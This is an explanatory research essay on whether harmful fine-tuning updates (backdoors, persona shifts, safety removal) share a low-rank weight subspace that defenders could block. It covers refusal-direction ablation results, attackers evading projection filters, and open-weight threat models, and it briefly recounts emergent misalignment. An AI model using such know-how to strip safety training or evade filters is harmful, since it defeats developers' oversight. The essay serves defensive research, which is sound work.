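# Do harmful fine-tuning updates share a low-rank subspace that defenses could target?

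## What would it mean for harmful updates to share a subspace?

Fine-tuning trains a language model on more data after its main training, either to fit it to a particular task or to make it more useful overall (Bengio, Clare et al., *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Companies fine-tune models to write in a house style or to answer questions about their own products. Fine-tuning can also do harm by giving a model a hidden backdoor, shifting its persona or removing its safety training. Each of these harms results from a change in the numbers that make up the model. One hypothesis is that these changes lie along a small number of common directions, even though the harms look different from the outside. If so, a defender could block those directions during fine-tuning and let all other learning through.

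### Weights, activations and updates

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers arranged in large matrices, often a few hundred of them. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output, change with each input. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies a list of activations x by a weight matrix W and passes on the result, h = Wx. A list of d numbers is also a point in a d-dimensional space, which is why researchers speak of directions. In many models with about eight billion weights, d is 4,096.

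Fine-tuning changes a model's weights from W to W + ΔW. The update ΔW is usually computed separately for each weight matrix. In full fine-tuning, every entry of ΔW can vary freely.

Much fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* and which needs less computing power than full fine-tuning. It freezes W and restricts the update to a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A LoRA update never has more than r directions, because r is chosen before training. If such an update makes a model harmful, then r directions per matrix were enough, but we can't infer that unrestricted training would also have produced a low-rank update.

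### Three kinds of implant

Call an unwanted behavior that someone trains into a model, on purpose or not, an implant. Three kinds matter here.

Safety removal is the clearest kind of harmful update. A model that refused to write a phishing email in a bank's name before fine-tuning will write one afterwards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the deliberate version as anti-refusal training, in which a malicious actor trains OpenAI's gpt-oss model to stop following the company's refusal policies.

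A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Suppose a model summarizes product reviews fairly, but writes a positive summary of any review that contains the words "blue heron". Ordinary testing will probably miss this because testers have no reason to try that phrase.

A persona shift changes the character that a model presents across many topics. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, broad bad behavior that follows fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts the standard example, in which an aligned model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code begins to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to code.

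It is not obvious that different kinds of harmful updates should have anything in common in the weights. A backdoor changes the model's behavior only when a rare trigger appears, while a persona shift affects its responses to all kinds of prompts.

### Counting the directions in an update

The standard tool for finding the directions in a matrix is the singular value decomposition. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

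ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the part of the input along the direction vᵢ, scales it by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs the result along the direction uᵢ. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The singular values are ordered from largest to smallest by convention. The rank of the matrix is the number of singular values above zero. A matrix is low-rank if a few of these pieces add up to it exactly or nearly.

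A toy update with rows (5, 3, 0), (3, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) has singular values 8, 2 and 1, along the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1). (The matrix is symmetric, so its input and output directions coincide. In a real update they generally differ.) No singular value is zero, so the rank is 3, the maximum for a 3×3 matrix. The squared singular values are 64, 4 and 1. Their sum, 69, equals the sum of the squared entries, and researchers call it the energy of the update. Still, the first direction holds 93% of the energy.

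The participation ratio turns such shares into an effective count of directions. If pᵢ is the share of the energy in direction i, the ratio is 1/Σpᵢ². For the toy update it is 69²/(64² + 4² + 1²), or about 1.16. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains why the ratio is a "softer" version of rank. If n of the values entering the formula are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly n. If one of those n values then shrinks a little, the ratio falls to between n − 1 and n.

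Other measures weight the strong directions differently. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compares five of them, and their values on the toy update range from 1 to 3.

| Measure | How it counts | Toy update |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Singular values at least 1% as large as the top one | 3 |
| Entropy effective rank | Exponential of the entropy of the singular values, each taken as a share of their sum | 2.14 |
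| 90% energy rank | Directions needed to hold 90% of the energy | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σpᵢ² | 1.16 |
| Stable rank | Total energy divided by the energy of the top direction | 1.08 |

Altaf found that real updates have a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, so the same disagreement arises on a larger scale. Two authors can correctly describe the same update, one as nearly full-rank and the other as concentrated.

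A raw count also means little without a comparison. A square matrix of pure noise has a stable rank of about a quarter of its size, so a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix scores about 1,024, which could be mistaken for structure if seen alone. Altaf therefore asks for the same measure on a noise matrix of the same shape, but considers even that a low bar because the difference between almost any two trained models clears it. For a claim about alignment training, the relevant comparison is a fine-tune on data without alignment content. Similarly, if a harmful update is no more concentrated than an equally long fine-tune on Wikipedia, its concentration is not evidence of anything specific to harm.

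### Projection and overlap

A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a few chosen directions. If the columns of a matrix U are k perpendicular unit vectors, the matrix P = UUᵀ projects onto the subspace they span. Multiplying a vector by Uᵀ gives its component along each direction, and multiplying the result by U combines those components into the vector's projection. The matrix I − P, where I is the identity matrix, gives the part of the vector that P removes.

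If the only column of U is the top direction of the toy update, PΔW has rows (4, 4, 0), (4, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The remainder, (I − P)ΔW, has rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The two parts add up to the original matrix, and their energies, 64 and 5, add up to its energy, 69. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls the fraction of energy that survives a projection the energy-kept ratio. Here P keeps 93% and I − P keeps 7%.

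The simplest subspace defense uses the second operation. The defender estimates which directions harmful updates use, builds P from them, and keeps only (I − P)ΔW from a new fine-tune. Multiplying from the left restricts the update's output directions. Null-space defenses multiply from the right, which restricts its input directions.

Whether one subspace can catch many implants depends on how far their subspaces coincide. Let U₁ and U₂ hold the top k directions of two different updates. Their overlap is

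‖U₁ᵀU₂‖² / k,

where the numerator adds up the squared cosines of the angles between every direction in one set and every direction in the other. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. Hu and colleagues used a version of this measure to compare LoRA updates, and Ponkshe and colleagues use another under the name mode subspace overlap. For LoRA it is safer than comparing the thin matrices themselves. As *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) points out, many different pairs of B and A multiply to the same ΔW, so two factors can look unrelated while the updates are identical.

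Even unrelated subspaces overlap somewhat. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in d dimensions sum to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. The squared length of the vector's projection onto a given k-dimensional subspace therefore averages k/d. The same is true of each basis vector of a random k-dimensional subspace, so two such subspaces have an expected overlap of k/d. If the subspaces differ in dimension and the formula divides by the smaller dimension, the expected overlap is the larger dimension divided by d. Two random planes in three-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 2/3, so an observed 0.6 would be slightly below chance. Two random 8-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 8/4,096, or about 0.002.

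In that larger space, an overlap of 0.1 is some fifty times chance, which is too large to be a coincidence, so the two updates have something in common. But on average, 90% of each subspace lies outside the other. If a defender projected out one subspace, an update spread evenly over the other would lose 10% of its energy and keep about 95% of its length. Nadaf reports a similar case for two subspaces of activations, with an overlap of 0.097 against a chance level of about 0.0016. Nadaf interprets this as a sign that the two are mostly distinct, which seems right.

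Multiples of chance can also mislead because the chance level shrinks as the space grows. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.11 between training gradients for different tasks in a small synthetic model, where the chance level is about 0.00006. That is roughly 1,800 times chance, while Nadaf's nearly equal overlap is about 60 times chance. The multiple helps rule out coincidence, but how much a projection could catch depends on the overlap itself.

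The overlap is also an average. With eight directions, a score of 0.1 could mean that all eight overlap slightly with the other subspace, or that one is mostly shared and the other seven are not shared at all. If that one direction carried the harmful behavior, blocking it might work well despite the low score. Researchers can't determine this from geometry alone, so they have to remove the direction and observe how the model behaves.

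### Four separate claims

"Harmful updates share a low-rank subspace" runs together several claims that can be true or false independently.

| Claim | What it states | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | A harmful update does its work through few directions | The harm disappears when only the top few directions of the update remain |
| Sharing | Separately trained harmful updates use the same few directions | Overlap near chance, or a subspace built from known implants that misses new ones |
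| Specificity | Useful updates make little use of those directions | Useful updates lie in the subspace as much as harmful ones, or blocking it costs as much useful learning as harm |
| Necessity | Training cannot produce the harm without those directions | A single fine-tune that stays outside the subspace and still produces the harm |

Every backdoor might need just one direction, but a different one for each trigger, in which case the updates would be concentrated but not shared. If all fine-tuning on a given model, harmful or not, ran along the same few sensitive directions, the updates would share a subspace that isn't specific to harm. Harmful training might also favor certain directions only because they produce the harmful behavior fastest. If a defense blocked those directions, training could still succeed more slowly along others, so necessity would fail even if concentration, sharing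 and specificity all held.

Ponkshe and colleagues set two criteria for a "safety subspace", a subspace that supposedly holds a model's safety training. Updates that affect safety, whether from alignment or harmful fine-tuning, should lie mostly inside it, and updates for unrelated tasks should barely overlap with it. These criteria correspond to sharing and specificity in the table, and a defense needs both. The defender can build the subspace only from known implants, so the filter can catch new ones only if their updates lie in the same subspace. Without specificity, it would also block the customer's legitimate training.

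How much a defense interferes with useful fine-tuning depends mostly on how many directions it must block to stop harmful updates. Blocking eight randomly chosen directions out of 4,096 removes about 0.2% of a typical update, and blocking 2,048 removes half. A defense could in principle still target a large subspace, but only if useful updates overlapped unusually little with it.

Necessity is easy to forget and harder to establish than the other three. Observing ordinary training shows only which directions it uses by default. To test whether harmful training needs those directions, a researcher has to block them and train again. One success outside the subspace refutes necessity, but even many failures may only mean that nobody tried the right data or trained for long enough. Specificity can be looser than the table suggests, because useful training that uses the blocked directions by default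 may still reach its goal another way. A defender wants useful learning to have such an alternative and harmful learning to have none, and it isn't clear in advance why a model would have that property.

### Shared activations, separate weights

Each of the four claims can be made about weights or about activations, and evidence for one version does not carry over to the other. An update ΔW changes a layer's activations by ΔWx, which also depends on the input x.

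Suppose one update is uv₁ᵀ and another is uv₂ᵀ, where v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. On the input v₁ + v₂, both updates push the activations in the direction u by the same amount. A defender who looked only at these activations would conclude that the updates are the same. But they respond to different features of the input, so a filter that removed v₁ from the input would not affect the second update.

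The gap is wider when the updates are in different layers. An update in layer 5 and an update in layer 15 can both move the activations of layer 20 along u, even though they change different weight matrices. The layer 5 update doesn't have to write along u, because later layers can turn a signal in another direction into one along u.

*Recoverable but Not Stationary* approximates the change in an activation as D·δθ, where δθ is a small change to all the weights and D records how sensitive that activation is to each weight. D maps millions or billions of numbers to a few thousand, so a great many different weight changes must produce the same activation change on a given input. A defender therefore cannot infer the weight change from the activation change alone. For this reason, Nadaf separates a "read" channel in the activations from a "write" channel in the weights, and found that blocking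 the same subspace had different outcomes in each.

### Who controls the training

How much necessity a defense needs depends on who runs the fine-tuning and whether anyone is trying to get around the filter.

In the mildest situation, a customer of a fine-tuning service accidentally uploads a file with a few bad examples in it. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) reports that the provider of such a service usually aligns a model, hosts it, and runs a light second round of training on the customer's file, typically with LoRA, assuming that the model's refusals will survive. They may not, even if the file contains nothing overtly harmful. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that outliers and skewed distributions in seemingly benign data can also erode alignment. Because nobody in this situation is trying to evade the defense, it would mostly need sharing and specificity, along with a weak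 form of necessity, namely that ordinary training does not happen to produce harmful behavior through updates outside the subspace.

A hostile customer of the same service is a harder problem. *Surgery* (2026) assumes that a proportion p of the uploaded samples are harmful and that the provider cannot separate them from the harmless ones. The provider still runs the training, so it can apply I − P at every step, and it hosts the finished model, so it can test it and refuse to serve it. But the customer chooses the data. An adaptive attacker, one who knows the defense and trains with it in mind, can look for data that teaches the harmful behavior through directions the filter does not remove. Necessity now has to hold for any file such a customer might upload.

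A provider that openly releases a model's weights loses all control over later training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes an asymmetry in which the defender acts once, before release, and the attacker controls every update afterwards, including the data, the objective and the training length. The developer also cannot take the model back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with closed models, which a developer can patch or withdraw.

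An attacker who holds the weights can simply leave the projection out of the training code. *SDD* (2025) concludes more generally that developers can't enforce limits on how an attacker trains an open model, so any defense must be built into the model before release. Even if all four claims were true, then, knowing the right subspace would not by itself protect an open model. The developer would have to change the released weights so that moving along those directions no longer brought the harm back, and that change would have to survive as much further training as an attacker was willing to pay for. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to raise the attacker's costs.

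## How low-dimensional is fine-tuning in general?

A harmful update that uses few directions is unusual only if ordinary updates use many. Several lines of research suggest that ordinary training can also work with surprisingly few, but their methods of counting directions differ, and their results don't all support the same conclusion.

### Training inside a random subspace

One approach is to restrict training to a few directions, chosen at random, and see whether it still works. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, write the D weights of a network as

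θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ holds the starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers that starts at zero. Training adjusts only z, so the weights can move only within a random d-dimensional subspace around the starting point. The experimenters then repeat the training with larger and larger d. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which the network reaches 90% of the performance of normal training. They settled on 90% because the dimension needed for a full match varied widely and sometimes came close to D.

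Their toy case has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. Raising one weight and lowering another in the same group by the same amount leaves every sum unchanged, and there are 990 independent changes of this kind. The solutions therefore fill a 990-dimensional space, and the intrinsic dimension is 1,000 − 990 = 10, which equals the number of constraints.

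Algebra shows why ten random directions are enough. We can write the constraints as Aθ = b, where A has one row per group. Inside the random subspace they become (AP)z = b − Aθ₀, which is ten equations in d unknowns. If d is 10, AP is a random square matrix, which is invertible with probability one, so there is exactly one solution. If d is 9, there are more equations than unknowns and almost certainly no solution. When Li and colleagues ran this experiment, solutions first appeared at d = 10.

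*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure to define intrinsic dimension as the smallest dimension at which a random plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. The paper proves that for flat solution sets, like the one in the toy case, the probability jumps from zero to one at exactly this dimension. A real network's solutions generally form a curved set, and its intrinsic dimension also depends on the set's overall shape.

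For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Li and colleagues measured an intrinsic dimension of about 750, or 0.4% of its 199,210 weights. They also tried 20 networks of different widths and depths on the same task. The largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, so nearly every extra weight added another dimension to the set of solutions.

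### The numbers for language models

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to fine-tuning, with θ₀ as the pretrained weights. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, language models that are small by current standards, to classify text. One task, MRPC, is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and has about 3,700 training examples. The other, QQP, is to decide the same about two questions, and has about 363,000. They trained each model on each task 100 times, with values of d between 10 and 10,000. The figures below come from a version of the method that also learns how far to move each layer.

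| Model | Intrinsic dimension, MRPC | Intrinsic dimension, QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million weights, so MRPC needed fewer than one trained number per million weights. These figures are upper bounds, because a well-chosen subspace could be smaller than a random one. However, the 90% threshold is lenient. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, the restricted version meets the threshold at 76.5%. On a balanced yes-or-no task, where guessing scores 50%, that is only about three quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing.

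The intrinsic dimension also fell as models improved. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six datasets every 10,000 steps. The dimension fell throughout pretraining, even though the pretraining objective did not reward this, and it stayed higher for hard tasks than for easy ones. Across a wider set of models, larger ones tended to need fewer dimensions. If the trend extends to today's chat models, most fine-tuning of them, harmful or not, should require training very few numbers.

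A low intrinsic dimension is poor evidence that the weight updates are low-rank, or even concentrated in a few directions within each matrix. Intrinsic dimension counts directions in the space of all the weights, while rank counts directions within a single weight matrix. If we take one random direction in the space of all weights and split it into matrices, each matrix will almost certainly have full rank. The 207 parameters needed to fine-tune RoBERTa-Large on MRPC therefore probably produced a full-rank ΔW in every layer, with singular values much like those of noise. Conversely, a rank-1 update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can vary in 8,191 independent ways.

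### Many subspaces work

The experimenters drew their subspaces at random. Two random 207-dimensional subspaces of a 355-million-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, with an expected overlap of less than one in a million, yet training can be expected to succeed in either. The update therefore doesn't have to lie in one particular small subspace. If the same is true of harmful training, knowing where one harmful update lies reveals little about where the next one could lie.

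Some subspaces support training better than others. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports that confining a network's training to either of two specially chosen subspaces, with about 750 and 1,000 dimensions, did little damage to the final result. Training confined to another part of weight space made no progress. Some directions therefore contribute little to learning, and a defense that allowed updates only in those directions would block benign training as well as harmful training.

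Fine-tuning can succeed in random subspaces and still require movement along a particular direction. In a small version of an example from Araya and colleagues, two weights start at (0, 0) and must sum to 1. The updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) both solve the problem, and their overlap is zero. A defender who had seen only the first update and blocked its direction would not stop the second. But every solution, including these two, has the same component along the diagonal (1, 1), which is (½, ½). A filter that removed this component from updates would make the problem unsolvable. An update can therefore lie mostly outside a subspace and still depend on its small component inside it.

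The toy problem with 1,000 weights has ten such directions, one for each group, and they are easy to find because unrestricted gradient descent moves straight along them. A defender is unlikely to face such an easy problem. In a neural network, the directions that change a given output depend on the current weights, so a set that is complete at the start of training may not stay complete. A behavior such as complying with harmful requests also involves a great many inputs and acceptable outputs, whereas the toy problem has only ten fixed sums.

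I therefore think the intrinsic-dimension results are evidence against a small subspace that contains all successful updates, and weaker evidence against one in which every successful update must have a component.

 The more direct test is to run the random-subspace experiment on harmful data.

### Does learning happen where the gradient points?

Other research examines the directions in which unrestricted training tends to move the weights. Each training step moves them against the gradient, the direction in which the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) rises fastest. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) compared the gradient with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its top eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply.

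Gur-Ari and colleagues found that in image classifiers, after a short period of training, the gradient lies almost entirely in the span of the top eigenvectors of the loss Hessian, with one eigenvector per class. For a ten-class task, that is ten directions in the space of all the network's weights. This subspace stayed largely the same over hundreds of steps or more, and they suggested that learning may happen mostly inside it. However, they also saw strong alignment when they trained on random labels, so the pattern doesn't depend on what the network is learning.

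Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested the suggestion by altering the updates during training. They first trained three small networks, including a Transformer (the architecture behind current language models), until the gradient lay almost wholly in the dominant subspace, the span of those top eigenvectors. They then recomputed the subspace at every step and kept only the part of each update inside it. The loss stopped falling, although the networks still had plenty to learn (the Transformer's training accuracy was about 69% when the change was made). When they instead removed that part and kept the small remainder, training worked as well as before.

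Song and colleagues explain the alignment by comparing the loss to a steep-sided valley with a gently sloping floor. For example, the loss ½(1000x² + y²) is lowest at (0, 0). At the point (0.01, 0.5) the gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost entirely along x, even though x is already close to 0 and most of the remaining loss comes from y. Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, and the resulting noise keeps moving x away from 0. Most of the gradient's length therefore goes to correcting x, and little goes to the useful progress along y. When Song and colleagues switched to computing the gradient on all the training data at once, which removes the noise, the alignment quickly disappeared.

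Later work supports this result. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that training entirely outside the dominant subspace from the first step often matches or beats normal training, although it tends to be unstable at larger step sizes. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* argues that the dominant subspace affects how steep the loss becomes during training much more than it affects how far the loss falls.

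The closest evidence from language models comes from *BSFA* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its method estimates the dominant directions from recent updates, then enlarges the part of each new update that lies outside them. This roughly doubled the pretraining speed of two small LLaMA models, with 72 million and 134 million weights. The result fits the valley picture, but it comes from pretraining small models, so it is still uncertain how well the picture describes fine-tuning a large one.

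A subspace can contain most of a gradient's energy even though little of the learning happens there. In Song and colleagues' experiments, filtering out nearly all of each gradient did not slow learning at all. So even if safety-related gradients were found to be low-rank, we wouldn't know whether a defense could prevent learning by blocking those directions until someone blocked them and trained again. The total update ΔW is probably a better guide than any single gradient, because much of the back-and-forth movement across the loss valley cancels out over many steps.

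### Do unrelated adapters share a subspace?

The results so far concern single training runs, but showing that updates share a subspace requires comparing several runs. The largest study of this for ordinary training is *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* by Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025). They argue that networks with the same architecture converge on a common low-dimensional subspace in each layer, whatever their task. They examined more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters (the trained pairs of thin matrices B and A) for the language model Mistral-7B, each for a different text task.

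The adapters have rank 16, so in each layer an adapter's two factors, A and B, supply 16 vectors each. For every layer, Kaushik and colleagues stacked the vectors from all 500 adapters into two tables of 8,000 rows, one for A and one for B. They subtracted each table's average row and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the rows vary most. In every layer, 16 or fewer directions accounted for most of the variation.

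They then tested whether those directions could represent adapters that had not been used to find them. They set aside the adapters for nine tasks, projected each one onto the shared directions, and ran the model with the projected adapter, without further training. The scores below are Rouge-L, which measures how closely the model's text matches a reference answer.

| Adapters used to find the subspace | Rouge-L on the nine unseen tasks |
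|---|---|
| 50 | 55.8 |
| 150 | 66.1 |
| 250 | 71.9 |
| 450 | 72.3 |
| Original adapters, no projection | 73.7 |

With 450 source adapters, the projected versions kept 98% of the original score. This is a better test than a plot of variance because it measures what the model can still do. But the comparison doesn't include Mistral without an adapter, so we can't tell how much the projected update contributed to the score of 72.3.

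The study's comparisons with chance are also limited. One is a reference curve for how the variation would spread out if every model had learned its own separate directions. The other is a "secondary subspace" built from the directions left after removing the top ones. Adapters projected onto it did far worse, but this was likely from the start because the method had already ranked these directions as holding less of the variation. Another experiment learned new tasks by training only the coefficients of the shared directions. This matched ordinary LoRA on six language-understanding tasks, averaging 84.0 against 83.7. But Aghajanyan and colleagues showed that random subspaces can also support fine-tuning, so the score alone does not establish that the shared directions are special. A random subspace of the same size would be a more informative control for this experiment.

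Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that they analyzed the stored LoRA factors, which are not unique, rather than the updates themselves. Initialization could matter too, because LoRA normally starts A at random and B at zero. If all 500 adapters started from the same random A and training changed it only slightly, the A factors would share about 16 directions for that reason alone. Analyzing ΔW = BA would not remove the problem, because the input directions of ΔW always come from the rows of A. Shared directions in the B factors would need another explanation.

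Fully fine-tuned models, such as 50 versions of LLaMA-3-8B, provide less direct evidence about updates because the study decomposed their weights, not the changes made by fine-tuning. It subtracted only an average vector, which leaves most of the shared pretrained matrix in place. Models that start from the same weights and change them slightly will share a subspace almost regardless of what they learn.

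### Why harmful updates need a benign control

Even with these reservations, it is quite plausible that LoRA adapters for the same model overlap far more than random subspaces would. If so, overlap above chance is not enough to show that harmful updates share something specific to harm. Suppose the top 16 directions of two backdoor adapters have an overlap of 0.40 in a 4,096-dimensional space, about a hundred times chance. If a backdoor adapter and an adapter for summarizing emails overlap by 0.38, almost all of the similarity between the two backdoor adapters comes from their both being adapters for the same model. Projecting out the shared directions would then damage the email summarizer about as much as the backdoor.

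A useful control would therefore be a benign adapter for the same model, trained with the same rank, step size, number of steps and data format. Each adapter should start from a different random A. Researchers could also remove the directions that benign adapters share from the harmful adapters before comparing them. A defender might instead allow only updates that fit inside the subspace of a pool of valid adapters. That would help only if harmful updates fit there less well than useful ones, and the experiments on benign adapters cannot show whether they do.

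## Does removing safety training use directions of its own?

Researchers have studied safety removal more than any other kind of harmful update. A short fine-tune on harmful examples can undo a model's refusals, possibly because safety training changed the model along only a few directions and harmful fine-tuning reverses that change. There is good evidence that refusals depend on relatively few directions, but much less evidence about the updates that remove them. Comparisons between these updates and useful ones are also discouraging for defenders.

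### The refusal direction

The idea comes largely from a 2024 finding about activations. Arditi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones, which gave what is known as the refusal direction. According to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026), this one direction strongly controlled refusal in every model Arditi and colleagues studied. Removing it from the activations suppressed refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

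A single refusal direction explains less of a model's refusal behavior in larger models. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) measured how often four Qwen 3 models complied with harmful requests with one, three or five refusal directions removed.

| Qwen 3 model | None removed | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
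| 4 billion | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| 14 billion | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing even five directions had little effect on the largest model. Either refusal in that model depends on more than five directions, or the method missed the right ones. The figures for the smallest model probably make refusal look more concentrated than it is, because removing random directions also raised that model's compliance, from 22% to 45%.

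In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already found several directions in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the model to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, and compared its activations before and after. With supervised fine-tuning, the activations shifted along essentially one direction in the first ten layers, then along more directions up to about layer 20. The strongest direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and weaker ones corresponded to prompt features such as role-playing or a hypothetical story.

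### Concentration in the weights

Activations don't show which weight changes matter to a defender. Wei and colleagues (2024) studied the weights directly, deleting selected weights and ranks to find those needed for refusals but not for general ability. Zong and colleagues report that this safety-critical region made up about 3% of the weights and 2.5% of the ranks. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, 2.5% of the ranks is about 100 directions, far more than one. Ponkshe and colleagues note that, in the same study, freezing this region during later fine-tuning was not enough to keep the model safe. Fine-tuning could evidently make the model unsafe by changing other weights.

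Zong and colleagues copied weights from each of two safety-trained models into a counterpart without the safety training. For each pair, they selected 30 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set, that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. Copying the MLP weights, which process each word separately, produced more refusals than copying the attention weights, which move information between words. The counts were 27 and 10 in the first pair, and 17 and 0 in the second. In all six searches for the most useful group of four MLP layers, layers 8 to 11 came first.

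These results locate refusal in certain layers, but an update confined to a few layers can still have full rank in each of their matrices. In five of the six searches, adding more safety-trained layers also sometimes reduced the number of refusals, so the effects of different weights aren't additive. Using projection to delete part of an update may therefore change the model in ways that are hard to predict from the deleted part alone.

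The boldest claim of low-rank structure concerns gradients. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 harmful examples, then repaired them by training on a single refusal for ten rounds. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.5% of harmful requests before the harmful fine-tuning, 95.5% after it, and none after the repair. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 23.6%, 98.5% and 16.4%, so the repaired model answered fewer harmful requests than the original.

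To explain why one example was enough, Zhang and colleagues decomposed the gradient that refusal examples produce in each weight matrix. Across four models, its top 20 directions held between 86% and 95% of the energy. The gradients of three single refusals had overlaps of 0.75 to 0.94 with the average gradient over a whole set of refusals. Moving each damaged model along only the top 20 directions of the gradient restored its safety to about the original level.

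They describe this as an intrinsic dimension below 20, but they count directions within each weight matrix, which is not what Aghajanyan and colleagues measured. Llama 2 7B has more than 200 such matrices. The gradient already fixes the relative distances to move along these directions, so only the overall step size is left to train.

Some of the concentration is also a matter of arithmetic. For a layer h = Wx, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is

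G = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δₜxₜᵀ,

with one term for each of the example's t tokens (words or pieces of words). Here xᵢ is the layer's input at token i, and δᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. Each term has rank 1, so a 30-token refusal cannot produce a gradient with more than 30 directions in any matrix. The same limit applies to a 30-token cake recipe.

The overlap between one example and the whole set is more informative, because a large set of examples can span many more directions. But a small subspace inside a much larger one scores as high as two identical subspaces, because the score divides by the smaller rank. The effect also depended on the refusal. In a test on Llama 2 7B, a refusal about illegal activity reduced compliance with harmful requests from 95.2% to 0.6%, while a refusal about malware reduced it to 16.4%.

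### From safety training to its removal

Most of this evidence describes how safety training works, but the update that undoes it may work differently. Suppose a model refuses whenever a refusal signal r is stronger than a compliance signal c. Safety training might have raised r along a few directions. Harmful fine-tuning could then lower r along the same directions, or it could leave r unchanged and raise c along entirely different ones.

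Zhang and colleagues describe the main directions of their refusal gradients as nearly opposite to those of harmful gradients, which would favor the first possibility. The success of the repair is not enough to confirm it, though. If harmful training had raised c, a single refusal could still restore the model's behavior by raising r further, without reversing the change in c.

Useful updates can weaken safety too. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on benign data and found that the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after training on math problems, to 18.5% after training on database queries, and to 30.9% after training on dialogue summaries. Because the same update can be both useful and harmful, a filter has to remove the part that weakens safety and keep the part that teaches the task.

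### A direct test of specificity

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether that is possible, using five Llama and Qwen models with between one and seven billion weights. They built candidate safety subspaces from two kinds of weight update. The alignment update, Δ_A = W_A − W₀, is the difference between a developer's aligned model and its base model, so it also includes everything else the model learned during alignment, such as following instructions. To get a narrower update, they fine-tuned base models on safe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with safety labels. The safety update, Δ_S = W_S − W₀, is the difference between the fine-tuned model and its base model.

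For each weight matrix, they took the top k output directions of one of these updates and formed the projection P onto them. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails, and filtered the resulting update Δ in one of two ways before adding it back to the aligned model. Parallel projection keeps only PΔ, the part inside the candidate subspace, and orthogonal projection keeps (I − P)Δ, the part outside it. If the subspace were specific to safety, PΔ would contain much of a harmful update and little of a useful one.

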